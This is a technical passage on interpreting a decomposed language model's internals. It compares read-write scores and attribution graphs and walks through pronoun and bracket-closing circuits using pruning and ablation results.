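Cao and colleagues' score, which also measures whether one piece reads what another writes, contains information that co-activation lacks. Let $u$ be a piece's writing direction, $v$ its reading direction and $g$ its switch, which is 0 or 1. At a token where the input to the matrix is $x$, the piece writes $u$ at strength $e=g\,(v\cdot x)$. The score for a link from piece 1 to a later piece 2 is

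$$\text{Interact}(1,2)=\mathbb{E}\big[g_2\,e_1\big]\,(u_1\cdot v_2),$$

where the average covers many tokens. In the sequential example, layer 1 writes $h$ to a direction that layer 2 reads, so the score is positive. In a pure case of parallel sharing, layer 2 reads nothing that layer 1 has written, and the score is zero. The doubling of $x$ lies between these cases. Layer 2 receives $1.6x$, of which $0.6x$ comes from layer 1, so there is a real link, although most of what layer 2 reads was there from the start. The score can also miss links. If a piece writes positive values on some tokens and equally large negative values on others, they cancel in the average.

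Query and key pieces need a different formula because both write vectors that attention compares, and neither reads what the other writes. Cao and colleagues multiply the overlap of the two pieces' writing directions within one head by an average over tokens. As printed, that average evaluates both pieces at the same token, so it has the same weakness as VPD's clustering. To analyse particular heads, they instead looked for the pairs that contributed most to the attention between two chosen tokens.

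One test of the method used a circuit that other researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". A piece in a layer 3 head responds to repeated names, and a piece in a layer 5 head responds to repeated sequences. Both had high scores for two value pieces in a layer 8 head, which respond more strongly to the second mention of a name. When the pieces within each head were ranked by score, the layer 5 piece came first for one of these value pieces and third for the other, while the layer 3 piece came third and fourth.

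The result is a graph with links across several layers, and it keeps the intermediate steps that a single merged component would hide. But Cao and colleagues started from the known map and used it to choose which heads to examine and in what order. Their weight edits remove pairs of query and key pieces within one head. This supports the account of each step, but the evidence for the links between layers comes mainly from the scores.

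## How behaviours that cross layers appear in the decomposed language model

A language model may need several layers for a task even if no single piece of its decomposition spans more than one. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two such tasks through their four-layer model: choosing between "her" and "his", and closing a bracket. They mainly used attribution graphs, which show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular prompt. The bracket task also involves a component that their clustering algorithm built from pieces in two layers.

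### How the graph links pieces

Each node in an attribution graph is a subcomponent at one token position. Its activation is $a_c=V_c\cdot\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the vector that enters the piece's matrix and $V_c$ is the direction the piece reads. The edge from an earlier piece $c'$ to a later piece $c$ has the strength

$$\mathrm{attr}(c'\to c)=\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{*}\,a_{c'}\,g_{c'} .$$

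The derivative is the rate at which $a_c$ changes with $a_{c'}$. Multiplying it by $a_{c'}$ estimates how much the earlier piece contributed to $a_c$, and the importance $g_{c'}$ sets the edge to zero if that piece isn't needed for the prompt.

The asterisk stands for stopped gradients. An ordinary derivative would add up the effects along every route from $c'$ to $c$, including routes through other pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues block the gradient at all pieces except the source, so the edge measures only the direct effect. A direct effect can still skip layers, because whatever a piece writes stays in the residual stream.

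The doubling of $x$ shows the difference between ordinary derivatives and stopped gradients. For positive $x$, layer 1's writing piece adds $0.6x$ and layer 2's adds $0.4x$, of which $0.15x$ depends on layer 1. An ordinary derivative would credit layer 1's piece with $0.6x + 0.15x = 0.75x$ of the output. With stopped gradients, it gets $0.6x$, layer 2's piece gets $0.4x$ and the input gets $x$, which add up to exactly $2x$. The dependence between the layers has its own edge. Layer 2's reading piece receives $1.6x$, of which $0.6x$ comes from layer 1.

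In the sequential example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, layer 1's writing piece has an edge to layer 2 but none to the output, because the output does not use the direction that holds $h$. An attribution graph can therefore distinguish parallel sharing from a sequential mechanism, even when all the pieces are active on the same inputs and clustering would merge them.

The graph can also link pieces at different tokens. An edge from a key or value piece to an attention output piece may start at an earlier token, but all other edges connect pieces at the same token. The clustering algorithm compares pieces only at the same token, so it has no equivalent of these links.

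Bushnaq and colleagues also define an average edge over the whole dataset. They add up the attributions and divide by the source's total importance and the target's typical activation. One variant ignores the sign of the target's activation, so positive and negative effects don't cancel the way they can in Cao and colleagues' read-write score. But the two case studies use single prompts.

### Keeping only what one prediction needs

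Even a simple prompt usually activates hundreds of pieces, since the model makes a prediction at every token. To isolate one prediction, the group freezes all weights and calculates new importances for that prompt alone, starting from the pieces that VPD's predictor rated above zero. One part of the loss penalises high importances, and the other is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the masked model gives to the chosen token. Pieces whose importance falls to zero drop out of the graph.

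The results depend heavily on the masks. In adversarial pruning, the masked model has to predict the token under both random masks and masks that an optimiser chooses to damage the prediction. VPD's training shares masks between texts to keep them from exploiting noise, but masks can't be shared when there is only one prompt. Adversarial pruning therefore lets the optimiser change only the masks of pieces that the predictor initially scored above zero, and gives all other pieces random masks. As a result, a piece that the predictor wrongly scored at zero is tested less strictly.

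In plain pruning, each mask equals its importance. This removes all the unimportant pieces together and tests no other combination.

Plain and adversarial pruning both reward a high probability for the chosen token, whatever probability the original model gave it. Plain pruning can therefore improve its score by dropping pieces that support other tokens. Dropping them doesn't improve the adversarial score, because the optimiser can leave those pieces fully on. The group mentions matching the model's entire distribution at that position as an alternative, which would remove the incentive.

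### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To do this, it has to predict a pronoun after "lost" and use the gender of "princess". Adversarial pruning leaves 150 pieces for this prediction, while plain pruning leaves six.

| Masks | Probability of "her" with 150 pieces | With six pieces |
|---|---|---|
| each mask equal to the importance | 1.000 | 0.895 |
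| random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two pathways, which correspond almost exactly to the two strongest pathways in the larger graph. One carries gender from "princess" to "lost":

| Token | Matrix | Piece |
|---|---|---|
| "princess" | layer 0 MLP input | 327 |
| "princess" | layer 0 MLP output | 3473 |
| "princess" | layer 3 attention value | 676 |
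| "lost" | layer 3 attention output | 281 |

Piece 327 reads the embedding of "princess" and activates piece 3473, which responds to female names and words about women. The output of piece 3473 stays in the residual stream until layer 3, where piece 676 reads it. Attention then carries the information to "lost", and piece 281 raises the probability of "her". Piece 3473 is also active in other contexts, perhaps mainly scientific ones, so it seems to have more than one function.

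When Bushnaq and colleagues removed piece 281, the last in the pathway, from the full model, the top prediction changed to "his". This is direct evidence that the piece matters. The account of the earlier pieces relies on the attributions and on which texts activate them. The query and key pieces that direct the attention are active on almost every token, so the model appears to attend to the preceding token as it generally does, rather than search specifically for a gendered noun.

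The decomposition represents this sequential mechanism in layers 0 and 3 as separate pieces. The clustering algorithm is unlikely to join them all, because piece 281 acts at a different token from the other three and piece 3473 is also active on texts where the others are not needed. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the pathway piece by piece and report no single component that contains all of it.

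The other pathway begins at "lost". Piece 401 of layer 2's MLP input matrix responds to verbs and activates piece 773 of the output matrix, which is important in several situations, including when the model is about to predict an object pronoun. Piece 401's importance depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is 1 on the first "like" and 0 on the second, which is not a verb. In the larger graph, piece 401 gets some of its information from verb-related pieces in layer 0, so this pathway also crosses layers. Plain pruning removed the layer 0 pieces and kept only the two in layer 2.

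### Why six pieces are not enough

The six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost", although random masks reduce the probability there to 0.275. An adversary with just four steps of search can push it below 0.0005 without touching any of the six, which suggests that they are not the whole mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress other pathways, which would predict different words. Plain pruning switches those pathways off, so the six pieces can predict "her" without suppressing them.

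Pruning with random masks alone did not solve the problem. The resulting graph had 14 pieces, and the probability of "her" again fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

It is less certain that the 150 pieces are enough. Their adversarial probability is 0.443, below the model's own 0.586, so even this graph misses something. The search also ran for only four steps, the same number as during pruning. Longer searches did far more damage to the decomposition as a whole, and one could well break the 150-piece graph too.

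A piece may remain in the graph only because it counteracts some unusual combination of masks. Such a piece would play only a small role in the unablated model. The group interpreted the strongest pathways and did not try to explain all 150 pieces.

### Replacing the princess with a prince

The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512 after "The prince lost". Adversarial pruning leaves 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same token in the princess graph. The shared pieces include the pathway from "lost" that promotes pronouns. As expected, the pieces that carry femaleness to "lost" are missing from the prince graph.

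Of the pieces in the two graphs, 55 appear only in the "princess" graph and 65 only in the "prince" graph, but gender may not account for all of them. The group used a weaker penalty on importance for "prince" (0.05) than for "princess" (0.09), and a weaker penalty tends to keep more pieces. They also did not prune the same prompt twice to measure how much a graph changes between runs.

Plain pruning again leaves six pieces, four of which carry information from "prince" to "lost". These four belong to the same four matrices as the gender pathway for "princess", but they are different pieces. They are less specific to gender, since they respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the group ran the princess prompt with only the six prince pieces, the model predicted "his". The group infers that male pronouns may be the default unless something in the text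 contradicts them. Removing piece 281 also changed the prediction to "his", which fits that idea.

For both prompts, information moves from layer 0 to layer 3 by the same route, and much of the rest of the computation is also shared. Dividing the computation into one male and one female mechanism would therefore oversimplify it.

### Closing an angle bracket

In the other case study, the prompt is `< u , v >`. After `v`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547, so it must still have information about a bracket that opened three tokens earlier. Adversarial pruning leaves 158 pieces, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets or other delimiters. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed some of them from the complete model:

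| Removed from the model | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.547 |
| MLP output piece 1414 in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| MLP output piece 1560 in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| both of these MLP pieces | 0.046 |
| the graph's attention output pieces in layer 1, at `v` | 0.015 |
| the graph's attention output pieces in layer 2, at `v` | 0.020 |
| the graph's attention output pieces in layer 3, except one | 0.498 |

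The two MLP pieces have the largest attributions to `>`. Without them, the model shifts probability to other delimiters such as `)`, so it still predicts a closing delimiter but no longer distinguishes which kind. The pieces must get the delimiter type from attention, which moves this information from `<` to `v` in layers 1, 2 and 3.

In layer 1, one query piece at `v` matches two key pieces at `<`. The query piece and one of the key pieces produce the model's general attention to preceding tokens. The other key piece is important on 16% of tokens, including punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Eight value pieces at `<` supply the information that attention moves. Three are fairly specific to angle brackets, while others respond to delimiters in general or to the start of a text. Five output pieces write the result at `v`, and one of them is active mainly while a left angle bracket remains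 unclosed.

Layer 2's query is more selective. Its two query pieces at `v` receive strong attributions from layer 0's MLP. One of them also receives a strong attribution from a layer 1 attention output piece that responds to markup and code, and a weaker one from the piece for unclosed angle brackets. The researchers conclude that layer 1 partly triggers a search in layer 2 for an opening delimiter, and that layer 2 then copies more information about it. The layers thus work partly in parallel, because both move information from `<`, and partly in sequence, because layer 2's search depends on layer 1's output.

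The ablations fit this account, though not equally well. Without layer 2's attention output, the probability of `)` rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of `]` from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer ranks the right kind first, which is a specific failure. Without layer 1's output, the top prediction becomes the end-of-text marker, at a probability of only 0.056. This looks like a broader disruption, so it is weaker evidence of what layer 1 contributes to closing brackets.

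Layer 3's attention hardly matters here, apart from one piece that was excluded from the ablation. Removing that piece destroys the prediction, probably because it sets the typical size of activations for many later pieces.

Plain masks, which are set equal to each piece's importance, would have hidden layer 1's role. Removing the layer 1 output pieces from the 158-piece graph lowers the probability of `>` to 0.021 under adversarial masks but leaves it at about 1 under plain masks. Pruning with plain masks gives a 14-piece graph for this prompt. The route that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in it runs from layer 0's MLP to a value piece in layer 2, then to the MLP pieces in layers 2 and 3, bypassing layer 1's attention completely. This graph fails under adversarial masks, and anyone who relied on it would leave out a layer that the model needs.

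The model also predicts `>` directly after `u`, with a probability of 0.119. The graph for that prediction has a similar structure but lacks the attention pieces at `u` and the comma, so the longer context seems to strengthen an existing prediction. After the comma, the model does not predict a closing bracket.

### Do the two MLP layers back each other up?

If layers 2 and 3 could compensate for each other, removing either MLP piece would do limited harm, and removing both would do more than the sum of the separate losses. On the scale of log probability, this seems to happen:

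| Removed | Fall in log probability | Fall in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| layer 3 piece | 1.24 | 1.86 |
| layer 2 piece | 0.81 | 1.32 |
| sum of the two | 2.05 | 3.19 |
| both together | 2.48 | 3.22 |

The excess of 0.42 almost disappears in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which is the better scale for this comparison. The model uses softmax to convert its token scores into probabilities. If each piece adds a fixed amount to the score of `>` and leaves the other scores alone, the falls in log odds add up exactly. The falls in log probability do not, because a given change in score changes the log probability less when the probability is near one half than when it is small. On this simple assumption, removing both pieces should leave `>` with a probability of 0.048. The measured value is 0.046, so the evidence for backup is weak.

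The figures also don't show that the layers are independent. In the 14-piece graph, the layer 2 piece has strong edges to two MLP input pieces in layer 3, which activate the layer 3 output piece. Such a dependence would make the separate losses overstate the joint loss, as in the doubling of $x$, while backup would make them understate it, so the two effects could cancel. One could test this by removing the layer 2 piece and measuring whether the layer 3 piece becomes more or less active, but Bushnaq and colleagues report only the resulting probabilities for one prompt.

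### A component with pieces in two layers

One of the value pieces for angle brackets in layer 1 belongs to a component that also includes two value pieces in layer 2. This component is the clearest example so far of one that crosses layers in a trained language model.

| Layer | Matrix | Piece | Token in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attention value | 102 | `<` |
| 2 | attention value | 121 | `<` |
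| 2 | attention value | 484 | `<` |

All the component's pieces seem to be important mainly on left angle brackets, including tokens that also contain other characters, such as `></`. Bushnaq and colleagues name the three pieces that appear in this graph but do not list every piece in the component, so there may be others.

In both layers, the value pieces read the residual stream at `<` and produce information that attention can move to later tokens. The most natural interpretation is parallel sharing, with each layer contributing to a record of the open bracket. But the information layer 1 moves to `v` can influence where layer 2 attends, while layer 2's values arrive after that attention is computed and can only affect later steps. The three pieces could therefore serve two different functions, both triggered by `<`.

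The clustering algorithm cannot settle this, because it joins pieces that are important at the same tokens, regardless of what happens to their outputs. The same rule limits the component to a small part of the bracket circuit. The query pieces and the attention output pieces work at `v`, so this prompt provides no basis for including them.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not report an ablation of the component. Their attention ablations removed the graph's output pieces for a layer, which also blocks what other value pieces supply. A direct test would remove piece 102 in layer 1 alone, the two layer 2 pieces alone, and then all three. If the pieces support `>` independently, the fall in log odds from removing all three should roughly equal the sum of the other two falls. If piece 102 mainly helps to trigger layer 2's search, removing it should also reduce the attention from `v` to `<` in layer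 2. These ablations would not show whether another training run or another value of $\alpha$ would produce the same component.

The component's effect on this prediction might be small. Seven other layer 2 value pieces in the graph respond to left angle brackets or delimiters, including the one that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in the plain graph's core pathway. Two of the seven belong to a different four-piece component, which responds to left angle brackets, curly brackets, opening quotation marks and the start of links. The locations of its other two pieces are not given.

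Mayner later tested groups of pieces from the same model, but not this component, on prompts that call for a closing delimiter or a possessive pronoun. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups selected by co-activation lowered the log probability of "her" by 14.24. Running the model with only those groups recovered 99.9% of the difference between all pieces off and all pieces on.

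These results show that groups based on co-activation can contain much of what a behaviour needs, but both tests have limits. The fall of 14.24 is larger than a switch to uniform guessing could cause, so the removal did more than delete information about gender. The recovery test switches off all other pieces together, and the six princess pieces did well under the same kind of mask but failed under adversarial ones.

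### Influence without a formula

An attribution graph gives the strength of each influence for a given prompt, but not the function that turns earlier activations into later ones. The graph alone is therefore not enough to calculate the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish it from a computational graph, which would specify each step of the algorithm and could be run without the original model.

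In the sequential example, suppose that $h$ and $c$ are both 1. Layer 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h+c-1)$, and a small change in $h$ or $c$ changes the result by the same amount. The attributions would be identical if layer 2 computed $h+c-1$ without the ReLU, so a graph for a single prompt like this cannot distinguish the two functions. They differ when $h$ and $c$ are both 0, where the version with the ReLU returns 0 and the other returns −1.

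The problem is smaller for edges into query, key, value and MLP input pieces, because these pieces read the residual stream directly. Their activations are sums of what earlier pieces wrote, apart from a normalisation that rescales the stream. The edge from layer 1's attention output to layer 2's query is one of these, so it shows fairly directly what activates the query. The query's effect on the output is harder to judge, because it passes through softmax. As in APD, gradients can badly underestimate an influence when one token already receives nearly all the attention.

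Cao and colleagues used their read-write score, which does not rely on gradients, on layer 7's MLP in GPT-2 small and found a strong link from an input piece for broadcasters such as NBC and Fox to an output piece for news in general. The link suggests that the layer turns specific names into a broader topic, but it does not show how the neurons between the two pieces do so, or which other inputs would change the result.

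Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece in layer 2's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon. They changed its writing direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked but also affected other predictions, perhaps partly because layer 3 processes the new vector before it reaches the output. A conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. An attribution graph of the original model could not have shown how layer 3 would respond to the new vector, because it records only the influences of vectors present before the edit.

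### How pieces interact at the neurons

To turn an attribution graph into an algorithm, researchers would have to describe what happens at the nonlinearities. This could be very complicated for an MLP output piece, because its activation is a weighted sum of many neurons, each of which may respond to a combination of all the active input pieces.

The group has a theoretical reason to expect something simpler. Suppose one MLP layer stores the city where the Eiffel Tower stands and also performs arithmetic on months. If the pieces for these two jobs strongly affected the same neurons at the same time, they would interfere with each other's results, so training should prevent this overlap. Pieces that are almost always active are an exception because they may interact with nearly all the others.

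As a preliminary check, the group estimated how much pairs of MLP input pieces overlap at the neurons. Goodfire's online version gives the measure as

$$I_{c,c'}=\frac{\sum_i |U_{i,c}|\,|U_{i,c'}|}{\sum_i |U_{i,c}|^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_{b,t}|g_{b,t,c}\,a_{b,t,c}|\,|g_{b,t,c'}\,a_{b,t,c'}|}{\sum_{b,t}|g_{b,t,c}\,a_{b,t,c}|^2}.$$

The first fraction compares the weights that connect the two pieces to each neuron $i$. The second compares how strongly the pieces are active on the same tokens, where $b$ is the text and $t$ is the position. A piece has a value of 1 with itself, so a much smaller value for another piece means the other piece has little influence on the neurons the first one uses.

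The measure depends on the order of the pair. Suppose pieces $c$ and $c'$ always have the same activation and connect to the same neurons, but the weights of $c'$ are one tenth as large. Then $I_{c,c'}$ is 0.1 and $I_{c',c}$ is 10. The stronger piece largely determines whether the neurons fire, so we could often describe its effect without mentioning the weaker piece, but not the reverse.

In layer 0, most pairs of pieces had values far below 1. Many of the large values were for pairs within the same component or pairs that included one of a few pieces that interacted with almost all others. If that pattern held generally, researchers could study the neurons one component at a time and treat the few widespread pieces separately.

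However, the agreement with the components is partly built in, because the clustering algorithm groups pieces that are active together, which also makes the second fraction in the measure large. The overlap in weights is more independent evidence, but the published plots show only the product of the two fractions.

Layer 1 had particularly many strong interactions, which the group takes as a possible sign that the layer's decomposition is faulty. It also has the fewest live pieces of the four layers. One of the angle-bracket component's three known pieces is in layer 1, which adds some uncertainty to that component. However, that piece belongs to the attention, and the interaction measure covers only the MLP.

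Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude. It does not capture whether two pieces push a neuron in the same or opposite directions, or whether their interaction changes the model's output. It also compares only pieces that enter the same MLP layer. A simple pattern within a layer would make each step of a pathway easier to describe, but researchers would still have to work out how one layer's output changes the computation in the next.
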